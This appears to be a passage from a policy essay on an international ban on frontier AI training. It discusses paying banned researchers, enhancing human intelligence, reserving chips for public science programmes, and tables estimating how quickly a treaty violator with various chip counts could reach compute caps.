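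Governments could also hire the AI researchers whose work they had banned. Scher and colleagues point to a centre that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying all 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the American federal research budget. Medicine and climate science would gain skilled people, who would also have less reason to join a secret AI project. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber found some evidence that this works when they surveyed 602 Russian scientists in the early 2000s. Those with Western grants were less willing to consider working for countries such as North Korea, though they may have differed from the others to begin with.

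Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence as the way out of a ban, but this would take much longer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that today's scientists rely too much on trial and error for a problem they must solve on the first attempt. Current methods of enhancement offer small gains. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos by their genes would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Children born in 2030 would be unlikely to lead research before the late 2050s. If biologists found a much stronger method, some of the people it produced might use their abilities to build superintelligence sooner.

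### Reserving computers for science

A treaty could guarantee a share of the world's permitted chips to the public programmes that already give scientists time on supercomputers. The American INCITE programme awards up to 60 percent of the time on the country's leading open-science machines to projects chosen partly by peer review. Researchers can also apply for computing time through Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC programme.

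| Programme | A main machine | Approximate size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (United States) | Frontier | 14,700 | 19 hours |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 2 days |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 hours |

The times assume the whole machine runs at its top 16-bit speed, so real runs would take at least twice as long. Existing public machines could still do most of the training that narrow scientific models need. At 40 percent of top speed, Isambard-AI could do about 1,200 training runs the size of AlphaFold 3's in a year. For these models, the wait for inspectors' approval would be a bigger problem than a shortage of chips.

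Simulations need much more computing, and demand would grow. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s. Reserving 1 percent would give scientists the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, more than three times as many as the three machines in the table have. Public programmes can also move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, American agencies, universities and companies formed a consortium that gave supercomputer time to about 100 COVID-19 projects.

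A government that seized all 150,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP, the size of a frontier training run in early 2025, in about eight days. Spreading the chips over many sites would make that harder but would also make them less useful for large simulations, which need many chips working closely together.

### What each exception gives a violator

A ban that does less damage is also less secure. Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter treaty that would have governments destroy existing AI chips as well as stop making new ones. A country that broke it might need a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. The researchers chose to keep the chips partly because they think inspectors can monitor them well enough.

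The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed to show how long a violator would need with different numbers of H100s.

| H100s available | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's cap | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

If governments exempted a university's 1,000-chip cluster from monitoring, its scientists would avoid a lot of paperwork, but anyone who misused the cluster could reach the cap in 12 days. Exemptions would do even more harm if governments also had to control inference, since a capable model needs few chips to run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checking what models are used for would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

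A short halt could keep exceptions few, because science would lose little in that time. Over a century, science would need exceptions much more, but each one would become more dangerous. If training methods improved by only 5 percent a year, then after 94 years a violator with 1,000 chips could do in 12 days what would take 100,000 chips today.
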